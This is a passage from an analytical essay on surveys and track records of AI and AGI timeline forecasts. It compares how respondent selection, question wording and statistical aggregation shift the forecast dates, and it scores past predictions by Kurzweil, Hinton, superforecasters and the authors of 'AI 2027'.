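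*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained that the comparison was a mistake. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts, went through the spreadsheet of data that Armstrong and Sotala had published. She could find no column showing whether a forecaster was an expert, but eight columns showed how each forecaster had reached the prediction, for example by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority".

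A mark under "expert authority" apparently meant that the prediction relied on expert judgement without further reasons. The forecaster could be an AI researcher trusting his own intuition, or a journalist repeating what researchers had told him. An AI researcher who argued from a model got no mark. The column had 62 marked predictions and 33 unmarked ones, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in the 2012 paper. Sotala thought someone must have misread the column, and both he and Armstrong accepted the correction.

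The paper had therefore compared two mixed groups. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Grace found only about ten obvious misplacements of this kind, though she had other doubts about 30 more entries. She concluded that the result reveals little about experts. Her correction doesn't show that experts forecast better than other people. It also doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical reasons for doubting such forecasts, because those came from research on other kinds of expert.

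Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by the work they did, and Grace published his figures with her correction. The group sizes in the last column below are inferred. They are the smallest that would produce his percentages, and they also reproduce his overall figures.

| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away | Probable number of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
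| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

AGI researchers' forecasts look more like those of futurists than those of other AI researchers. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and if the inferred group sizes are right, the 13% for "others" is a single prediction. The gap between the two kinds of AI researcher is 7 out of 13 against 6 out of 22. If both groups forecast alike, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six. The collection also includes only public predictions, and someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has less reason to make one.

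### Choosing the respondents

A survey can include people who would never have volunteered a date. In 2012 and 2013, for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked roughly 550 people in four groups when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

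| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median is the same as the AGI conferences' median, although the medians for the other three groups were all 2048 or later. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, partly because they were the most eager to answer. They also knew who was asking, since Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other.

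A ten-year difference is small for a forecast of this kind. The groups differed much more about how to build such a machine. Given a list of approaches that might contribute the most, 46% of the AGI group included whole brain emulation, while none of the most cited authors did. Whether AI researchers appear to take brain emulation seriously therefore depends on which group is asked.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, suspected that the AGI group had made the 2040 date too early. In January and February 2017, he used the same definition to survey 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics (Walsh, 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*).

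| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics specialists | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The 50% date from Walsh's AI specialists is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's overall median, and 11 years later than that of their most cited authors. AI had made rapid progress between the two surveys, which Walsh thought might have brought the dates forward, so the choice of respondents is a likely reason why his were so much later. The answer options may also have contributed, because Müller and Bostrom let people pick any year up to 5000, while Walsh offered six dates plus "after 2100" and "never". His options did not include 2109 or 2118, which are estimates from the pattern of answers.

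Müller and Bostrom's respondents had answered much like Walsh's non-experts. Walsh's non-experts had followed a link at the end of an article about a computer beating some of the world's best poker players, which also discussed how many jobs machines might take. Readers who found the article exaggerated would have been less likely to click, so the respondents were not typical members of the public, and their answers are weak evidence that people who know less about AI expect AGI sooner.

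Walsh also describes a poll from March 2016, in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when superintelligence would arrive, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni presented the results as a correction to alarm about superintelligence. But "more than 25 years" covers everything after 2041, so a fellow who agreed with Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors about 2050 would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. The only clear difference is the 25% who said "never", and they were asked about superintelligence, a higher bar than the human-level AI in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

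### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable.

| When they answered | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
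|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks or earlier, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But they all came from the same pool of researchers, so asking the wrong experts can't explain the difference.

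AI Impacts' own researchers say it is unclear why the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that automating all labour also requires companies to deploy the machines, but this doesn't explain the gap because both questions were about what would be feasible. The difference in wording is a more likely explanation. "Every task" may suggest activities like translating a page or writing a program, while "every occupation" may make people think of nurses and plumbers.

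In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski found that the earlier date, for tasks, had been reported far more widely than the later one, for occupations. He combined the two results with equal weight and got a 50% chance by 2073.

His analysis also shows how much the arithmetic matters. Each respondent gives only a few numbers, so the analyst fits a curve to them, F_i(t), which estimates the probability that respondent i would give for year t. Earlier analyses took the mean of the n curves:

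F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

Adamczewski took the median instead of the mean. Suppose that seven out of ten experts are certain that machines will do every job by 2100, and three are certain that they never will. The mean probability is 70% for 2100 and every later date, so it never reaches 80%. The median is 100%. With the mean, the 80% date for occupations in the 2023 survey was 2843, which reflects the sceptics and the fitted curves more than what a typical researcher expects. With the median and both questions combined, it was 2103.

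The year 2073 summarizes the typical answer better, but it isn't necessarily a better forecast, because it is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right. No calculation can show which question people understood better.

AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers only in September 2026, so the 2042 forecast predates all the systems released in 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the team sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of the recipients responded. The team thinks it probably heard from too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to find respondents. If employees there expect AGI sooner than academics do, a more complete sample would have given an earlier date.

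### Dates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute published some newer figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May, it surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It put the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

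The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

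The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. Including that chance, the probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which on the panel's figures is around 2057. This is approximate, since the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Still, comparing 2050 with the AI Impacts date of 2042 makes the panel look less cautious than it is.

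The definitions make the difference more surprising. In the AI Impacts question, machines have to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The institute's AGI doesn't have to do physical tasks, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost five times as much as a person. Someone who expects the first kind of machine by 2042 should expect the second by about then too. Yet the panel gave a later date for what looks like the easier goal, even though it answered more than a year later and AI Impacts' dates had been getting earlier. Waiting for a commercial product and for a majority to agree might explain a few years of the gap. The rest probably comes from who is on the panel, or from AI Impacts' respondents not taking "every task" literally.

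Asking what a panel will agree on can also cause confusion. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030, then presented the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, describes the problem. A panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. She would answer 25% for "rapid" while giving it no chance of being true. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. But a panellist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should still answer 2045.

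Experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar answers, while the public expected slower progress. When the institute asked by what year AI would be able to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the medians were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Walsh found the reverse, with non-experts expecting progress sooner than experts. Opinion may have changed since 2017, but the samples also differ. The institute weighted its public sample to match the US population, while Walsh had a self-selected group of people interested in AI.

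| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Central answer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Other researchers in the same survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| The institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that its AGI standard has been met | 2050, if before 2100 |
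| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Prediction markets and models of computing trends, early 2026 | Definitions vary | The 2030s |
| Researchers polled by Cybernews, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Within three to five years |

The figure for markets and models comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Traders on prediction markets choose to take part, so many are probably enthusiasts. Models of computing trends have no respondents, but their builders must still judge how much computing AGI needs.

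The last row comes from Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on a poll by the technology site Cybernews. Only 103 researchers took part, and they could qualify with preprints alone. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. But 52.4% said it requires a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were sure that current methods are enough. So at least 18% must have thought both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. A few of them may believe the breakthrough has happened. The others are predicting when someone will have a new idea, which Armstrong and Sotala considered the hardest kind of progress to forecast.

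The most alarming dates come from a much smaller group. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, saying that an "intelligence explosion" now seems likely in 2027. It also quotes warnings from Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The magazine describes AI safety as a small world and notes that Christiano and Cotra are married. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement among people who talk to each other this much adds little to what any one of them says. They could still be right, and they may follow the newest systems more closely than most of the researchers who answer surveys. But their views do not represent the field, and according to Mother Jones, even most of their own community expects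 the extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months.

### Disagreement among people who get the same question

Changing the respondents moved the median forecast by about 10 years within Müller and Bostrom's survey, and by about 20 years between their survey and Walsh's. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved it by more than 50 years. The wording of a question can therefore affect forecasts more than the choice of experts.

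Definitions seem to affect forecasts less than they should. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2061 as the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Within about a year, Walsh's AI specialists gave the same date for a much lower standard, machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person. The samples weren't identical, so this could be a coincidence. But we would also expect this result if people skim the definition and answer a vaguer question, such as when machines will be about as clever as we are.

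People with similar expertise disagree widely even when asked the same question. The dates given by Müller and Bostrom's 29 most cited authors had a standard deviation of 110 years. A few very late answers can inflate that number, but Etzioni's AAAI fellows were also divided. Some expected superintelligence within 25 years, and more than three times as many said it would never arrive. AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* also reports that individuals disagreed a lot on both of its questions. Picking respondents more carefully might move the median by a decade or two, but individual forecasts would still differ by much more than that.

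Part of the disagreement in the Cybernews poll is about the present. Nearly a quarter of the researchers said AGI already exists and the rest did not, although they had the same definition and could all use the same systems. They may disagree about what the systems can do, or about how wide a "wide range" of tasks has to be. More forecasting research would not settle either question, though better tests might help with the first.

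Comparing a survey with its own earlier editions avoids some of these problems, because the question stays the same. AI Impacts' date for tasks moved from 2061 in the 2016 edition to 2042 in the latest. More than half of that change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, but AI Impacts also went from drawing respondents from two publication venues to six over the same period, so new respondents may account for some of it. The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence because it questioned many of the same people twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. This suggests that at least some of the movement comes from people changing their minds. But they were all watching the same new systems and reading much of the same commentary,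 so their moving in the same direction is only weak evidence that the new forecasts are better than the old ones.

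## Whose predictions about AI have come true?

Many predictions about AI are now old enough to check. Checking them is a better way to find skilled forecasters than counting how many people agree, provided someone recorded the predictions and can tell whether they came true.

### Keeping score

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that a program will win a certain mathematics contest this year and a 30% chance that a robot will fold laundry as well as a person. The program wins and the robot fails. Her score is

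((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Ben gave both events 95%, so his score is (0.0025 + 0.9025) / 2, or about 0.45. A forecaster with no information could give every event 50% and score 0.25, which is better than Ben's score. One who picked probabilities at random would score 0.33 on average.

Nobody can do this calculation for "AI will transform medicine", because people will disagree about whether it happened, or for "robots may soon fold laundry", because a forecaster who says "may" can claim to have been right either way.

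A forecaster can also get a misleadingly high score by choosing only easy questions. Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% for accuracy, but notes that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who have made foolish ones. This takes some skill, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know when a new technology will arrive. By contrast, Luu found that Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft had an uncanny sense of which technologies would matter, but were too vague about dates for him to score them.

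### The founders and their colleagues

Hardly anyone knew more about the AI of the 1960s than Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders, yet both made predictions about AI that failed. In 1957 Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was also wrong. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. "Substantially" and "a generation" are less exact, but his prediction was wrong on any reasonable reading.

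But they were not typical of their field. In 1973 Donald Michie, the Edinburgh robot researcher who debated Lighthill, asked 63 people working in or around AI when machines would reach the level of an adult human.

| Time until adult-level AI | Researchers |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The 17 who expected adult-level AI within 20 years, by 1993, were wrong. The largest group expected it after 2023, which was correct unless the chatbots of that year count as adult-level.

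Stuart Armstrong, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, compared Michie's poll with the published predictions that he and Sotala had analysed. He found that the researchers in the poll were much more pessimistic, but cautioned that this was a single data point. Such a gap could arise if optimists publish more often. Suppose that the 17 optimists in the poll were five times as likely as the other 46 researchers to publish a prediction. About 65% of the published predictions (85 out of 131) would then be for thinking machines within 20 years, although only 27% of the researchers expected them that soon. Journalists also have more reason to quote someone who expects thinking machines soon than someone who expects none for fifty years.

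People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that choosing forecasters from an especially optimistic group makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier, and that using voluntary statements instead of surveys makes it less than a decade earlier. If those guesses are roughly right, a reader who knows a field only from its most quoted members could misjudge the field's expectations by a generation.

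### Kurzweil's grades

Ray Kurzweil has an unusually long record, because he published many dated predictions and later graded them. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in the late 1990s in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and counted 127 as correct or essentially correct. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he still cited the resulting 86% accuracy rate, and said 78% had been correct to the exact year. Asked for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

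Other people were much less generous. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers graded predictions from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group did so separately. A later group graded his predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results.

| Graders | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
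|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Later volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Some of the difference comes from how the predictions were counted. Armstrong split the book into 172 predictions, 25 more than Kurzweil did. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer graded the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. Many of his predictions also depended on each other. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that someone can turn one correct forecast about faster chips into a list of correct forecasts about laptops, supercomputers and software.

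The graders may have made mistakes too, for example by not knowing that a product already existed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score. But both groups of volunteers counted less than half of his predictions as successes, and it would take a lot of mistakes to raise either figure to 86%.

Armstrong still called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", because many of the predictions were so specific that getting even 30% right was far better than chance. He may be right, but nobody knows what accuracy to expect by chance for such a mixed list. Kurzweil also didn't give probabilities. Excluding undecided answers, about 52% of the nine volunteers' verdicts were "false" or "weakly false". If Kurzweil was certain of every prediction, his Brier score was therefore about 0.52, which is very bad. If he gave each one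 a 50% chance, it was 0.25. The book's confident tone suggests he was closer to certain.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. Hospitals still needed radiologists after five years, and they still do as the ten years run out. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

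Hinton was as well qualified as anyone to say what a neural network could learn from medical images. But whether his advice to stop training radiologists was sound depended on the rest of their job, which includes discussing cases with other doctors, performing procedures and taking responsibility for a diagnosis. It also depended on regulators and insurers, and on whether hospitals would order more scans once reading them became cheaper. A hospital manager knew more about most of this than he did. Radiologists had an interest in rejecting his forecast, but they knew how much of their day they spent looking at images.

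This was epistemic trespassing in Ballantyne's sense, and it could have done harm. A young doctor takes around five years to become a radiologist in the United States, so a country that followed Hinton's advice would have started running short of new radiologists at about the time he expected them to be unnecessary.

However, a single forecast isn't a track record, and people remember this one because it was so confident and so wrong. If "completely obvious" meant 95%, Hinton's Brier score for the five-year forecast was 0.90. In his own field, he was right about neural networks, which he spent decades developing when most AI researchers thought they were a dead end.

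### The 2016 survey, scored

Surveys avoid some of these problems because everyone answers the same questions and someone records all the answers. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers about six and a half years later. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible, close to the nine or so that the researchers had expected, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their forecasts.

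That is better than 0.25, but giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right number, so the researchers deserve some credit for getting the overall pace about right. Levermore found that they would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

The researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27 by his scoring method, so the researchers' advantage was smaller than his result suggests.

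To calculate the score, he mostly rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%. This treats 24 of the tasks as 10% forecasts, and AI achieved six of those, including writing good Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. These six tasks account for about 70% of the total error. Language models improved faster than the researchers expected, while robots and game-playing programs did worse.

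The result is fragile, as Levermore made clear. He was 90% confident that the number of feasible tasks was between 7 and 15. Each extra success among the tasks with a 10% forecast adds 0.025 to the score, so five more would raise it to 0.34, slightly worse than random guessing. The wording of the survey mattered too. Researchers who were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of a top-forty song by AI gave a median of 10 years, but those who were asked for the chance within 10 years gave a median of 27.5%. It isn't obvious which answer a grader should use.

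*Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), a smaller record, suggests when knowledge of the field helps. Brundage scored his own one-year predictions about AI at 0.22. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a vague sense that some part of AI was "hot".

### Specialists against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament between specialists and superforecasters. The 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

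| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

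Both the experts and the superforecasters badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Scoring their predictions as four yes-or-no forecasts gives Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. But four questions are very few, and they aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them.

The experts' advantage may also have come from a general optimism about technology. Their forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Since the experts expected faster progress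 than the superforecasters in both fields, their greater accuracy on AI is only weak evidence that they understood it better.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. They were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

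In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched its standing panel with 339 experts. These experts knew about the surprises of the previous three years, but the institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

### Enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

Enthusiasts have done better at predicting test scores. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year, run by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

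| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
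| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% when some people answered. But the forecasters correctly expected large gains on all five tests. They were much less accurate about money and public opinion. They forecast only about half the true revenue, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the error, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year.

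Predictions on social media for the same year look very different. Jessica Taylor collected whatever notable forecasts she came across for *2025 in AI predictions*, and found that most had overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this as false "in the relevant sense" because she thought counting lines of code was the wrong measure, though a grader who counted lines might have disagreed. Another forecaster gave a 60% probability that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so his score was 0.36.

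Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions. People who volunteered bold predictions mostly overestimated AI, as Taylor herself warned they would. In the 2022 tournament, where everyone had to answer the same questions, both groups underestimated it.

### How "AI 2027" has done so far

"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of its authors, says they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. He accepts that details make a story less likely to come true. A scenario with twenty independent statements, each 90% likely, has a 12% chance of being entirely right. The overall timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started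 writing.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the speed of progress with that in the AI 2027 scenario, rather than counting correct sentences, and concluded that the numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Coding scores were among the worst misses. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

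Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions were on track, according to the people who wrote it, including unreliable AI assistants that few people used and coding agents that many did. Some of these predictions were easy, and the writers admit that a few were already true at publication. AI 2027 also got the race between companies wrong. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of the others, while the writers later estimated the real lead at no more than two months.

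The authors graded their own predictions, so it counts in their favour that they published every item and did not choose the most flattering average. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a pace of 75%, or 84% with the median, but they preferred a lower figure because nearly half of the items were about computing power. They later raised their estimate to 70–90%. The new range is harder to interpret because they had dropped the mid-2025 test scores, which included one of their biggest misses.

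At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump to superintelligence in "AI 2027" would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But this assumes that only the story's speed is wrong. The 2025 results don't test its most important claim, that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence within a year or so.

Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, in a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. It lists some misses, including AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy and American limits on chip exports to China, which both came earlier than he had expected. AI-generated propaganda was less of a problem than he had predicted. This is impressive for a forecast made before ChatGPT, but Scott Alexander, who wrote the review, also co-wrote "AI 2027" and was introducing it to his readers. Many people wrote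 about the future of AI in 2021, and readers are more likely to remember the post that turned out well.

### Sceptics on the record

Some sceptics have made precise predictions and been right. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four tasks on a list he and Miles Brundage agreed on. Taylor judged that he was correct, and that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks. This shows that Marcus knew the limits of the systems of 2025 but, like Dreyfus's success in 1965, it doesn't show that those limits will last.

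Other sceptics were too cautious. In 2023 Taylor thought that by 2025 language models might write a 20-word sequence with particular patterns of repeated words, but would probably still fail at some similar puzzle that people find easy. She marked this prediction as false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from models that reason step by step. The superforecasters who gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance underestimated progress by much more.

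The roboticist Rodney Brooks has done the most to keep a public record of predictions about AI. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every year for 32 years. Brooks (2020) explained that he wanted to temper expectations, such as the belief that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) included sections on what he had nearly got wrong and what he had missed.

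Later that year, Brooks dropped the old tables from his annual reviews (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). Few of the dates were still to come, and many things had gone in directions that nobody expected in 2018. Any long-range forecast has this problem, because a question that seemed important when someone wrote it may not measure anything useful by the time it has an answer.

Sceptics' predictions can be as vague as enthusiasts'. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a reply to "AI 2027", predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The author deserves credit for publishing these predictions, but people who disagree about AI now will probably disagree about whether they came true.

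### From next year's test scores to AGI

Everyone with a good record of predicting AI earned it on questions other than AGI, mostly ones that were settled within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. So a reader has to decide how much a person's success at predicting test scores should count when that person predicts AGI.

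A forecaster's record on short-term AI questions deserves some weight in judging their AGI forecasts. Levermore cites evidence that people who forecast well on one subject tend to forecast well on others, although he found none on whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones. AGI forecasts also depend on beliefs about how fast AI is improving, and people who are repeatedly surprised by the next year's models probably have some of those beliefs wrong. If a group gave a 2% chance to something that happened within three years, its dates for harder achievements may well be too late. Some AGI forecasts are also short-term. If someone says in 2026 that AGI will arrive by 2028, their record on two-year forecasts covers the right length of time, even if the questions were easier.

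But so far these records have not favoured either side. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Epoch AI similarly found in the survey for 2025 that people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. An accurate forecaster was therefore about as likely to belong to one camp as the other, which makes Goldman's ratio close to 1. Skill may still carry over to longer forecasts, but these results can't show it, because the skilled forecasters disagree.

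Forecasters can disagree about when AGI will arrive because they don't agree on what a test score means. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who at the time expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Two people like them could make identical forecasts for every test in the table and still be decades apart on AGI, because one believes the tests measure most of what matters and the other doesn't. Extending a trend predicts next year's test score well, but nobody knows what score would amount to AGI, or whether any existing test could show it.

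I would therefore use short-term records mainly to rule people out.

If someone's predictions about the next two years keep turning out wrong, readers have reason to doubt that person's date for AGI, whether it is early or late. A good record makes a person's date worth considering, but people with equally good records have given very different dates.

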